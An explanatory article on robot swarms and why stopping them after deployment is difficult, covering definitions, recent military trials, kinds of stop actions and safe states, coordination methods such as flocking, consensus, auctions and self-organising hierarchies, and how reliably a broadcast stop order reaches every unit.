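# Robot swarms and the difficulty of halting them once deployed

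## What a robot swarm is and what halting it means

A robot swarm is a group of autonomous machines whose joint behaviour comes from their interactions, without anyone steering each one separately. The members, or units, can be drones, ground robots or boats. A person, the operator, gives the group a task, and the units divide the work among themselves. Swarms are usually compared to ants, fish and birds, which follow simple local rules, typically without a leader, and together do things that no single animal could do alone. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists reported military research programmes in eleven countries and the European Union, and also finds interest among rescue services, farmers, foresters and miners. They want a group that needs little supervision and carries on after losses, but these properties also make people ask whether anyone could call such a group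 off.

There is no agreed definition of a robot swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, offer a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. They found that experts also disagree on how many robots make a swarm, with some accepting two and others requiring at least forty. An expert definition in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, requires at least three. The number is a poor guide anyway, because robots become a swarm through their software, which a spectator cannot see. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons are separate and depend on what a machine does without a person.

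### Telling a swarm from other large groups

Three traits distinguish most swarms from other groups of robots. The units exchange information with each other, each unit adapts what it does to what the others are doing, and the group can continue after losing any one member.

In a remotely piloted fleet, ten pilots might fly ten drones over the same town. Each drone is linked to its own pilot but not to the other drones, so any adapting happens among the pilots. In its "Spider Web" operation of June 2025, Ukraine sent more than 100 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, against Russian air bases. The operation was large, complex and well coordinated, but The Cipher Brief describes it as relying heavily on human direction.

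Most drone light shows are not swarms, although they look much more like them. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip maker Intel flew 1,218 drones, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded every one of them and the drones had no decision-making autonomy. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call such behaviour collective but not collaborative, and the Lowy Institute excludes light shows on the same ground. Some cases are less clear, because drones that steer clear of one another to avoid collisions have some limited awareness of their neighbours. A Chinese company's show of 1,108 drones in 2017 allegedly went further, with drones landing by themselves when they fell out of step with the group. That is a useful safety feature, but a drone that lands because it has lost its place in a fixed plan is not meaningfully adapting to its neighbours.

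A missile salvo is a group of missiles fired together that then fly separately, each to its own aim point. The Lowy Institute puts several well-known drone attacks in roughly this class, including those on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields. Press reports had called these swarm attacks, but the drones did not communicate or cooperate on the way, and the institute considers each a "proto-swarm" at best. A salvo could also release a swarm. TWZ's *Army Eyes Unmanned Launcher Trucks Able To Fire Missiles* describes US Army interest in missiles that would release smaller munitions able to work together as a networked swarm, though this was a proposal and not a fielded weapon.

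A salvo of missiles can continue after one is shot down, but in a swarm the remaining units can also take over the lost unit's job. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that another drone might take the lost one's place, or the group might change its plan altogether.

| Group | Do units exchange information? | Do units adapt to each other? | Can it lose any one member and continue? |
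|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted fleet | No; each has a link to its own pilot | Only through the pilots | Yes, and a pilot may redirect another drone to the task |
| Pre-programmed light show | Usually not | No, beyond avoiding collisions | Yes, with a gap in the picture |
| Salvo of missiles | No | No | Yes, but nothing takes over the lost missile's target |
| Group with a leader and followers | Yes | Followers adapt to the leader | Only if another unit can replace the leader |
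| Decentralised swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes; other units take over the work |

A group is decentralised when there is no single unit or station that all the others depend on for their decisions. Most swarm designs aim for this. A group with one indispensable leader cannot keep working if it loses that leader, even if its makers call it a swarm.

### What armed forces had demonstrated by late 2026

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judged in 2020 that robotic swarms were not yet operational and that the technology was brittle. By 2026, armed forces had demonstrated much more, mostly on training grounds.

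The British case is small and comparatively well documented. Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK defence ministry, reported in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams supplied competing designs, one led by BlueBear, which Saab owns, and the other a consortium led by Applied Intuition. The Army tried both on representative battlefield tasks in realistic surroundings. Dstl describes the demonstrations as "collective control", in which an operator commands the group rather than each aircraft, at a high level of technical readiness. The aircraft are intended for reconnaissance and surveillance, and further trials are due in 2026 and 2027. Dstl's release supports the claim that eight drones can work together, but it contains no results on stopping the group or on how the group coped when an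 aircraft dropped out.

On 12 November 2026, at the Grafenwoehr training area in Bavaria, the US Army demonstrated a drone attack launched from an uncrewed ground vehicle called R3NEGADE. The vehicle drove out of a six-metre shipping container, a cargo drone dropped smoke on a practice target, and the vehicle then launched 18 drones, which attacked the target. *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе*, a Ukrainian report from 24tv.ua, says the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command described the strike as autonomous. It takes the figure of 18 from the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. TV Azteca, crediting US Army Europe and Africa, gives the same sequence and adds that no soldier stood by operating the drones. Soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade flew a separate strike with an ordinary piloted drone.

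It is unclear from the public record whether the drones at Grafenwoehr operated as a swarm, because the Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work or how the coordination algorithms functioned. Chip.pl's *Mieści się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów* (2026) concludes that the drones may have cooperated during the attack, or each may have carried out a task prepared beforehand. In the second case, they were a salvo rather than a swarm. The word "coordinated" fits both readings, because a planner can coordinate 18 separate routes before launch. The Army has not explained how the drones would cope with jamming or a moving target, either of which would have required more than a fixed plan. Singsit's *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026) accurately presents the event as part of the Army's evaluation of options for future formations.

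In an earlier, smaller American test, on 8 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, troops launched four first-person-view drones, some carrying plastic explosive, at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports, from a video of the event, that one drone served as leader and guided the other three to their targets. A defence official said that a single operator had commanded the drones through a common communication system, but did not specify whether or how the group used AI. Information clearly passed between the drones, but it is not known whether the three followers could have finished the attack without their leader, or therefore whether stopping the leader would have stopped all four.

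The US military is also testing ground robots that work together. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports a test at Fort Knox of robots able to coordinate attacks. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

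Claims about combat use are harder to check. DefenseScoop repeats reports that Israel used the first real drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the Lowy Institute's statement that no state or armed group was capable of operational swarms. The most specific claim is a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Cipher Brief, that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. The specialists The Cipher Brief interviewed were cautious. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, thought that the components existed but that nobody had yet assembled them into a real swarm, and the retired rear admiral Mike Studeman called true swarms for complex operations "probably a bridge too far today".

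These positions are closer than they look. A group of five drones that share information and decide among themselves which one strikes next would meet the definition above, but fall well short of the large group Bendett and Studeman have in mind, which adapts to a changing battlefield under jamming and fire. Groups of up to eight have flown cooperatively in trials and, if the Swarmer report is right, in combat. Much larger groups have cooperated in less demanding settings. Harvard researchers ran a swarm of 1,000 small robots in 2014, and the US Air Force's Perdix test released 103 tiny drones that worked out their own flight paths in the air. Most of the alarm is about armed swarms of hundreds, which were still only planned.

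### Stop orders, halts and safe states

The Air Force at first asked for a flight plan for each Perdix drone, but the drones chose their paths in real time, so planners had to learn to specify a box of airspace instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make the general point that directly controlling each robot in a swarm is both impossible and counterproductive, so the operator has to direct the group as a whole. An order to stop is also given to the group, and it can fail in ways that an order to a single machine cannot.

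A stop order is a message telling units to end the mission. A halt is the intended result, in which every unit has ended the mission and can do no further harm. Sending the order does not guarantee a halt. If 15 of 18 drones land and three fly on, the operator has achieved a partial halt, which may be little better than no halt for people underneath the other three.

"Stop" can also mean at least six different things.

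| Action | What the unit does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends its task and stays ready to resume | The battery runs down; any weapon is still live |
| Abort | Gives up the present task, such as an attack run | The unit is still moving and needs a next instruction |
| Recall | Ends the mission and returns to a chosen place | It needs enough energy, working navigation and somewhere fit to receive it |
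| Disarm | Makes its weapon unable to fire or detonate | The vehicle itself can still hit something |
| Shutdown | Cuts power to its motors or computers | An aircraft falls; a road vehicle becomes an obstacle |
| Destruction | Breaks up, through its own charge or someone else's fire | Debris comes down, and possibly live explosive with it |

Only some of these actions are halts in the strict sense. A paused drone with a live warhead has not halted, because it can still do harm and one more message would restart it. An abort ends one attack but does not prevent the next. Operators therefore combine actions, and careful ones prepare more than one way of stopping. In June 2025, also at Grafenwoehr, American soldiers dropped a live grenade from a single small drone. DVIDS's *7ATC, DEVCOM Test sUAS-borne Live-Fire Grenade Drops in GTA* (2025), the Army's account, lists the precautions that the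 German defence ministry had approved: a boundary in the drone's software, other drones ready to intercept or disable it, and ground equipment to disrupt its signal. All of these were for one drone, and giving each drone in a group of 18 its own interceptor would double the number of aircraft in the air.

The right way to halt a unit depends on its safe state, the condition it should enter when it stops. For a factory robot, this is nearly always motionless with the power off. Mobile robots have no single safe state that applies in general.

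A quadcopter over a crowd can pause by hovering, but only until its battery runs low. Shutting it down is much more dangerous. Ignoring air resistance, a one-kilogram drone whose motors cut out at 30 metres hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at some 24 metres per second, with nearly 300 joules of energy, which is enough to injure someone badly. Landing straight down puts spinning rotors among people. The safe course is to fly sideways to open ground and land there, so the drone must keep flying, navigating and avoiding obstacles for some time after the operator has told it to stop.

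A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. To pause, it flies in a circle of radius *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the airspeed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 70 metres. If twenty drones receive a pause command at the same moment, each needs a separate area or altitude in which to circle, so the drones must keep coordinating or someone must have assigned each its own altitude beforehand.

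Some attack drones make one-way flights and cannot land intact. Recalling one brings explosives back to the people who launched it. If the drone can disarm itself, it should do so before returning or coming down somewhere empty. If it cannot, the least bad choice may be to crash it on ground that the operator knows to be clear, but over a town there may be no such ground. In some places, then, the drone has no safe state available, and this is due to the mission plan as much as to the drone itself.

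A driverless car can halt by standing still, but a stationary car can still block traffic or hold up an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco darkened many of the city's traffic lights, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in the road. Waymo suspended its service. The company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and that the outage had produced so many requests at once that answers came late. Each car's behavior was defensible, but together the cars caused a traffic jam in a city already dealing with an emergency.

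Many robotaxis with the same software met the same unusual condition at the same time and responded in the same way, so a cautious rule that works well for one car caused a city-wide blockage. A robotaxi fleet is not a swarm by the tests above, because each car drives for itself and requests human help, but a swarm of identical units would be vulnerable to the same effect. The episode also shows that a group of machines can stop when nobody has ordered it to.

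Laboratory robots had done that years before. Magnus Egerstedt, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran groups of tens and then hundreds of small robots in confined spaces. Each robot had a primary controller that pursued the task and a safety controller that took over when a collision looked imminent. In a crowd a collision looks imminent nearly all the time, so the safety controllers kept overriding the primary ones until, as Egerstedt put it in Inside Science's *Teams Of Robots Coordinate Tight, Crash-less Maneuvers* (2016), "the robots just stop doing stuff". His team then designed a safety controller that intervenes only when it must. Because the robots share rules, each can rely on certain behaviour from the others and accept a smaller gap. When the team told robots in a square formation to swap places with the ones opposite, they circled tightly around one another and came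 out on the far side, in a pattern that nobody had programmed. The robots went back to keeping a larger distance around an outsider that did not follow the rules.

The frozen robots had not halted in the sense defined above. Their task was still active, their motors still had power, and any robot would have moved off as soon as a gap opened. An observer who walked in among them, thinking they had halted, would have misjudged what they might do next. A recall may cause the same problem, though the experiment did not test this, because sending every unit to the same landing place at once creates the kind of crowd in which cautious safety rules can leave robots stuck. Carlo Pinciroli, a swarm researcher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, told Inside Science that he wanted to see the new controller in much larger groups and with broken-down robots among them. Stopping a real swarm would also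 be most urgent in those conditions.

### The argument that swarms are hard to halt

People who worry about halting swarms seldom set out their reasoning in full. It has five premises.

1. No single unit's stopping stops the group.
2. A stop order may not reach every unit.
3. Units that the order does not reach may continue.
4. People may decide too late.
5. Nobody can undo some of the acts that units commit before the halt.

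The conclusion is that an operator may be unable to halt a swarm before it does something irreversible, meaning something whose main effect nobody can undo at an acceptable cost or within a relevant time. In this form, the argument is valid but modest, because three of its premises are only possibilities, and almost any machine may fail. How much the argument should worry anyone depends on how often each possibility occurs with a given design in a given place.

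The premises also depend on each other. Failing to reach two drones out of eighteen with a halt order matters little if both are programmed to land after half a minute without a signal, but a great deal if they are programmed to finish the attack. The lost-link rule, which fixes what a unit does when it loses contact with its operator, is therefore as important as the radio. Timing and irreversibility are similarly connected. Stop latency is the time from the start of unwanted behaviour to the halt, including the time taken to notice the problem, decide, deliver the order and physically stop. Ten seconds of latency would spoil a picture in a light show, but in an armed attack all of the harm could happen in that time.

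The argument has no premise that covers the quadcopter over the crowd, which receives the order in time, obeys it, and causes harm by obeying. A sixth premise, that a unit may have no safe state within reach, would cover both this case and the armed drone over a town. The argument also lacks a comparison with the alternatives. Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell, and a missile with no receiver for new orders is harder to stop than a drone with a working radio, whether or not the drone belongs to a swarm. Someone choosing between a swarm and a salvo might reasonably find the swarm easier to call back. A swarm is probably harder to call back than a remotely piloted fleet, because each drone in the fleet already has a person assigned to watch it.

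The first premise sounds the most specific to swarms, but it is also true of a salvo. By itself it does little to make a group harder to halt, because an operator who can reach all the units at once does not need to find the one that matters. It does remove the fallback of ending the mission by stopping a single machine. Whether a particular group has that fallback depends on how its units coordinate. If one leader or one computer on the ground makes the group's decisions, a stop can still take effect there.

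## How the units coordinate

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide what is broadly called "control" of a swarm into command, control and coordination. Command is what a person orders the swarm to do. Control, in their narrower sense, is the arrangement that turns the order into tasks and passes them to the units. An order may go to one robot that instructs the rest, to several squad leaders, or to every unit at once. Coordination is how the units carry out the tasks together, for instance by following a leader or voting.

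A swarm can coordinate without a leader and still have a single point of command. For example, drones may settle their formation among themselves but take every order from one radio on the ground. The description "no central control" is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can stop a swarm.

Commands to swarms are still fairly crude. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judged that a swarm could follow an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, as long as a programmer had first defined "red thing" and "boundary". They thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Operators can also pick a behaviour from a library stored on every unit, or approve or reject plans that the machines propose. A stop order is easier to express, because every unit can do roughly the same thing.

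### Flocking rules and averaging

The best-known coordination method came from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, an American graphics programmer, produced lifelike flocks on a screen by giving each simulated bird three rules:

1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: steer towards the average heading of the neighbours.
3. Cohesion: steer towards the average position of the neighbours.

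Many times a second, each bird finds which others are within a set distance, works out a steering correction for each rule, multiplies each correction by a weight and adds the results. It then moves a little and starts again. With well-chosen weights, the flock turns together and regroups after passing an obstacle. Birds collide if the separation weight is too low, and the flock scatters if the cohesion weight is too low.

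If one drone is removed from such a flock, its neighbours keep following the same rules. None of the three rules refers to an operator or the end of the flight, so a designer who wants the flock to stop must add a fourth that overrides them. The designer must also decide whether a landed drone still counts as a neighbour. If it does, the cohesion rule will pull airborne drones towards it.

Alignment is an example of a more general method, averaging consensus, by which units agree on a number without anyone collecting all the values. The number could be a heading, a speed or a meeting time. Each unit repeatedly moves its own value part of the way towards those of its neighbours:

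x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

Here x_i(k) is the value unit i holds at step k, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is a small positive number that sets how far a unit moves at each step.

Suppose four robots stand in a line, each receiving signals only from the robots next to it, with headings of 0, 10, 20 and 50 degrees and ε = 0.25. Robot 1's only neighbour is robot 2, whose heading differs by 10 degrees, so robot 1 turns by a quarter of that, to 2.5. Robot 2 has neighbours at 0 and 20, so the differences cancel and it stays at 10. Robot 3 turns by a quarter of (10 − 20) + (50 − 20), or 5 degrees, to 25. Robot 4 turns 7.5 degrees towards robot 3's heading, to 42.5.

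| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 42.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 25.6 | 38.1 | 20 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20 |

The mean stays at 20 as long as every link works in both directions, because each link then moves its two robots by equal and opposite amounts. After 20 steps all four robots are within a degree of the mean, although robot 1 never receives a message directly from robot 4. A safe ε is less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has, which here means less than one half. Larger steps can make the values overshoot and swing back and forth. Robots in a long line converge slowly, and doubling this one to eight robots would roughly quadruple the number of steps. Headings close to north need a different calculation, because the plain average of 350 and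 10 degrees is 180, which is south.

In the same example, shutting down one robot does not stop the others. If robot 4 shuts down after the first step, the other three carry on and agree on 12.5 degrees instead of 20. If robot 2 shuts down, the line breaks and the group splits in two, with robot 1 continuing alone at 2.5 degrees while robots 3 and 4 settle on 33.75.

### Auctions and marks in the environment

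When robots need to do different things, they often divide up the tasks by auction. For each task, every robot calculates a bid, usually based on the distance it would have to travel or the energy it would use, and the robot with the lowest bid takes the task.

Suppose drone A is at the start of a ten-kilometre road and drone B is at the far end, with sites to inspect at kilometres 2, 7 and 9. For each site, each drone bids the extra kilometres it would have to fly, and the lower bid wins. For kilometre 2, A bids 2 and B bids 8, so A wins. For kilometre 7, A bids 5 because it would continue from kilometre 2, but B bids 3 and wins. B will pass kilometre 9 on the way, so it bids 0 and wins that site too.

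Suppose the operator recalls B before it reaches either site. The auction software treats B as a drone that can no longer do its work, so it auctions the sites at kilometres 7 and 9 again and A takes both. If the sites had been targets, recalling B would not have spared either one. To end the mission, the operator has to cancel the tasks or stop every drone that could bid for them.

One robot can act as auctioneer, but the group does not need one. Each robot can instead keep a list of the best bid it has heard for each task, compare lists with its neighbours and adopt any better bid, until all the lists match. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli classify both auctions and voting as consensus methods, and note that a robot may use these methods to work out the other robots' roles as well as its own. The cancellation of a task has to spread through the lists in the same way. Unless the designer has given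 cancellations priority over bids, a robot with an old list could put the task back up for auction.

Ants and termites coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings, without addressing each other. Biologists call this stigmergy. An ant leaves a scent trail on its way back from food, other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and the scent evaporates once the food has run out. Robots can coordinate in a similar way through marks on a shared digital map or through the structure they are building. The Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* mentions a group of termite-inspired robots that the computer scientist Radhika Nagpal's team at Harvard presented in 2014. These robots carry out construction tasks together, and each places its next block based on what is already there.

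The marks that robots leave to guide one another can outlast the robots that left them. If an operator withdraws half of the robots from a search, the rest will still follow the trails that the withdrawn robots left. The problem is smaller if the marks fade over time, and if they are stored on a shared map, an operator with access to it could delete them all at once. A half-finished wall does not fade, and would prompt any builder robot still running to continue it.

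### A thousand robots without a leader

Researchers have tested most of these methods far more in simulation than on physical robots, partly because robots cost money and need upkeep. According to Harvard's Wyss Institute, only a few swarms of more than 100 robots had existed when Harvard researchers ran their thousand-robot experiment in 2014.

*Kilobot*, by Rubenstein, Ahler and Nagpal, describes a robot designed to be cheap enough to build in large numbers. Each Kilobot contains about $14 worth of parts and vibrates to move forward on stiff legs at around one centimetre per second. It exchanges messages with other Kilobots up to ten centimetres away by bouncing infrared light off the table. The brightness of the light indicates how far away a neighbour is, but not in which direction. A Kilobot on its own cannot reliably travel in a circle.

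The Harvard team packed 1,024 of these robots together on a table and loaded the same program and picture of a shape into each. A person then put four specially programmed "seed" robots at the edge of the pack to mark where the shape should start. The robots then formed the shape on their own in four steps.

1. The seeds sent out a message containing a number that went up by one each time a robot passed it on, so that every robot learned how many hops it was from the seeds.
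2. Robots that found, by comparing numbers with their neighbours, that they were on the outside of the pack began to move. They did so a few at a time, at random, to avoid jams, and followed the edge of the pack round to the seeds.
3. A moving robot measured its distance to at least three stationary robots that already knew their positions, and calculated its own from these.
4. Once inside the outline, the robot kept going until it was about to leave the shape again or came up against a stationary robot with the same hop number. It then stopped for good, and later arrivals could use it as a reference point.

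The full swarm formed two different shapes, each in about 12 hours. The team also ran 11 trials with smaller groups, including ten in which roughly 100 robots formed the same rectangle. Every trial produced the shape without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot. The shapes came out somewhat warped, and slow robots caused traffic jams behind them. Breakdowns were unavoidable with so many robots running for so long. Some motors stuck, and some robots pushed others out of place, which made the displaced robots' calculated positions wrong. A robot could not detect either problem by itself, but both changed the distances its neighbours measured. A stuck robot could then reset its motors or signal the others to go around it.

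*Technical Problems With "Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm"* (2017), a critique of the experiment, points out that a human had to place the seeds and that relying on hop numbers also imposes limits. This is a reasonable objection to calling the process fully self-organised, but the seeds only marked a starting place and gave no directions afterwards. Later work has gone further in removing such fixed points. In *Decentralised construction of a global coordinate system in a large swarm* (2023), Kilobots worked out on their own which of them were at the corners, on the borders and in the middle. Every robot calculated its coordinates correctly in every experiment, both in simulation and with physical robots.

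Removing almost any one of the 1,024 robots would not have ended the assembly. The researchers could easily stop all of them, however, because an infrared transmitter above the table sends messages to every Kilobot at once. One person at a computer can use it to load, start, pause or stop the program on all of the robots. Rubenstein and colleagues included it to save time. If each robot had a switch that took three seconds to find and flip, one person would need 50 minutes to turn on 1,000 of them and another 50 to turn them off.

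The transmitter can reach only robots within range of its light. *Characterisation and upgrade of the communication between overhead controllers and Kilobots* reports that the table surface affects how far away the robots can receive the signal to start or stop an experiment. Still, one of the best-known demonstrations of leaderless coordination had a central off switch, which did not make the coordination any less decentralised.

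### Leaders, followers and temporary hierarchies

Leader-follower control is easier to understand and design. One unit follows a route, and each of the others keeps a set distance and direction from it or from another follower. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe versions in which the leader also assigns tasks, while a person chooses places and targets.

A designer can also build a leader into the averaging method by fixing one robot's value. The others keep averaging and all end up at that value. An operator who can reach only one unit could in principle stop the group this way, but it would be slow. If four drones are flying in a line at 10 metres per second, with ε still at 0.25, and the speed of an end drone is held at zero, the drone furthest from it needs 50 updates to slow to below one metre per second. At ten updates a second, that takes five seconds, and the drone travels about 24 metres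 before coming to rest. A stop order that each drone obeys and forwards unchanged would need only three hops. A faulty unit stuck at the wrong value would also pull the others towards it.

The weakness of having a leader is that the group may depend on it. Designers can plan for a successor, so that if the leader disappears, the robot with the lowest tail number takes over, or the one flying highest, provided it has the necessary equipment. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to an entire chain of command, which the robots built, repaired and rebuilt among themselves.

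Every robot in this system starts as the "brain" of a group of one, with its own copy of the mission goals and of the formation it should build. When robots from two groups come into view of each other, they compare a quality score, which is random unless the designer chooses otherwise. The robot with the lower score becomes the "child" of the other and brings along any robots beneath it. Children pass sensor information up to their parents, and parents pass movement instructions down, so the brain can steer the whole group while communicating only with nearby robots. Each child also weighs its parent's instructions against what it senses, so it can go around an obstacle without new instructions. A child that loses contact with its parent becomes a brain again, keeps the robots below it, and may later join another group.

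The team tested the system with small wheeled robots and quadcopters, without satellite positioning or remote control. The robots crossed a field of obstacles, squeezed between narrowing walls, chose the wider of two openings, and sent out a party to find missing robots. The team ran each mission at least five times with eight real robots and 50 times in simulation with up to 65 robots, and the robots completed it every time. In the obstacle mission, the first robot to see the marker at the destination reported it up the chain. The brain then stopped moving, and the others settled into place around it. This shows that one robot in a hierarchy can bring the whole group to rest, although here the stop was the planned end of a task and not a response to a stop order.

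The researchers also disabled robots remotely, and a failed quadcopter landed where it was. When the brain failed, another robot already in the group immediately replaced it and continued the mission. In five trials with real robots, the researchers permanently disabled several robots without replacing them. The remaining robots carried on, although losing a quadcopter cut off some of the ground robots, which depend on the quadcopters' cameras. In simulations where each of 65 robots had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing, the robots still able to move reorganised themselves in all 100 trials.

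These experiments are about the most direct experimental support available for the premise that stopping one unit does not stop the group. Nobody tried to call the robots off, but the result would probably have been similar if someone had. A brain that responds to a stop order only by landing looks the same as a brain that has failed, and the design replaces failed brains. To stop the group, the brain would have to pass on the order before landing, and the other robots would have to treat the order as the end of the mission instead of replacing the brain.

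Zhu and colleagues also simulated the loss of all radio communication between the 65 robots for half a second, one second or 30 seconds, with 50 trials of each. The group re-formed and continued its mission every time, leaving behind at most three robots, or just under 5 percent. The result was the same when the robots temporarily lost their vision. Losing radio contact for 30 seconds therefore did not halt the group, and the robots left behind had not necessarily halted either, because a robot that loses its parent becomes the brain of its own group. However, the researchers tested communication failures only in simulation, and their real machines were slow laboratory robots. The system was also fully reliable only up to 125 robots. Between 220 and 250, about a fifth of simulated groups failed to form in the time allowed.

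The design could make halting easier because any robot, not only the brain, can trigger a reaction across the whole group. It does this by sending a signal, which each robot forwards to every connected robot that does not already have it. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated emergency. If designers made a stop order one of these signals, an operator could give it to any robot in range without knowing which one was currently the brain.

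### Avoiding collisions without any messages

*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) proposes a way for robots to avoid collisions when their radio links are unreliable or under attack. The robots have the same rules from the start and do not communicate while they are moving. Fish in a school similarly coordinate by watching each other, and drivers can pass within a metre or two at high speed because both know the rules of the road.

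The rules require each robot to keep a safe way to brake. At each step, every robot measures where the others are and how fast they are going, and calculates the path each would take if it braked in a straight line to a stop. For each pair of robots, it then sets a flat boundary halfway between their predicted positions. It may make any move that keeps its braking path on its own side of the boundary, with a margin for its size. The other robot does the same calculation and stays on its side. If every robot has a safe way to brake now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can carry on braking. Schildbach proves from this that the robots never collide, provided that they start from a safe arrangement.

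The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the robots are identical, measure each other's positions and speeds without error, share a synchronised clock and meet no wind or other disturbance. The tests were two simulations with five robots, each two metres across and able to stop from its top speed in one second. In one, the robots moved between random targets on a 20-metre square for 80 seconds, and in the other they passed through a bottleneck. The robots never collided, but they sometimes blocked each other and could not make progress, much like Egerstedt's crowded robots.

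If it works outside simulation, the method would make it safer to halt a swarm of ground robots or quadcopters, because every unit would always have a clear path to a stop, even without radio. Fixed-wing drones could not use it in this form because they cannot stop in the air. The method also does not help an order to halt reach the units. Units that need no messages to avoid collisions can keep moving when someone cuts the swarm's internal communications, so such interference would be a less effective way to stop them.

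### Where a stop order enters

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish four common control architectures. In centralised control, one robot receives the orders and instructs each of the others, as an air traffic control tower directs pilots who fly their own aircraft. In hierarchical control, orders go through squad leaders. In ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts an order to the whole swarm, and the units decide among themselves how to carry it out. In behavioural control, the operator also addresses the whole swarm but selects from behaviours already stored on each unit, which makes the result more predictable. Real systems often mix these architectures. The table also includes external control and the temporary hierarchy of Zhu and colleagues.

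| Architecture | Where a stop order enters | What remains running if that point fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computer outside the group, as in most light shows | The computer | Every unit, until its stored plan or lost-link rule ends the flight |
| One robot as central controller | That robot | The other units, under their lost-link rules; with a successor, the whole mission |
| Squad leaders | Each squad leader | The squad whose leader failed; the other squads can still stop |
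| Temporary hierarchy | The brain, or any robot if designers allow it | The mission, under a new brain |
| Ensemble-level or behavioural control | The receiver on every unit | One unit if its receiver fails; every unit if the operator's transmitter fails |

In every row of the table, something can keep running after the entry point fails. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an attack on a central controller could cripple the swarm, but a crippled swarm may still be running. An operator who sends a stop order through a working controller has a good chance of halting the swarm. Destroying the controller is less reliable, because the outcome then depends on the followers' lost-link rules and on whether one of them can take over.

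Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also compare the architectures on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence over behaviour. They conclude that no architecture does best on all five, and that the more sophisticated ones, which tend to be more resilient, leave the operator with less influence. Their ranking is theoretical and relative, intended as an analytical tool. The trade-off is convincing for detailed instructions, such as changing which drone searches which street, but less so for a stop order, which does not require the operator to understand or redirect the division of labour. They also find that orders take effect faster when they go straight to the whole swarm than when they pass through intermediate robots. A decentralised swarm with a receiver on each unit may therefore be quicker to stop than one with a long chain of command.

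Many systems called swarms have a central controller, and anyone in charge of it can stop them. A sceptic could therefore object that swarms without one hardly exist, which is largely correct for past demonstrations. Intel's Olympic show ran from one external computer, and at Camp Blanding an order from the single operator, or through the lead drone, might well have been enough to stop the swarm. Even the Kilobots had a transmitter overhead. The claim that swarms are inherently hard to halt is wrong for such systems, and a buyer can ask the maker where a stop order enters the system and see it tested.

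Armed forces are trying to build swarms that keep working under jamming and after losses. Designers therefore have a reason to add units that can take over from a lost leader, and to remove any point on which the whole group depends. They can do this without cutting off the operator by letting the units coordinate among themselves and giving each one its own receiver for stop orders. To halt a 100-drone swarm built this way, the operator does not have to find a leader but must get the same message through to all 100 receivers.

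## Getting a stop order to every unit

An operator can get a stop order to 100 drones in two ways. In a direct broadcast, one transmitter sends the order and every drone listens for it. In a relay, the operator reaches one or a few drones, and each drone that hears the order repeats it for its neighbours. A broadcast is fast and works even if the drones can't hear each other, but it misses any drone that is out of range or behind a building. A relay can get around the building, but it takes longer and needs a chain of drones, each within radio range of the next.

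Either method can fail, so the second premise, that a stop order may not reach every unit, is trivially true. The more important questions are how often an order misses some units and whether the operator would find out.

### The chance that every unit hears

Suppose each of 100 drones independently has a 99% chance of receiving a broadcast stop order. The chance that all of them receive it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one drone keeps flying in nearly two cases out of three. On average, one drone misses the order, and a typical failure leaves one or two still flying.

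Repeating the order makes it much more likely to reach every drone. A drone misses three independent transmissions with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so the chance that every drone in a swarm of 100 hears at least one of them is 0.999999^100, or about 99.99%. In general, if each of N units misses a transmission with probability q, and the operator sends the order k times, the chance that all of them hear it is (1 − q^k)^N.

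| Number of units | One transmission | Two transmissions | Three transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% |

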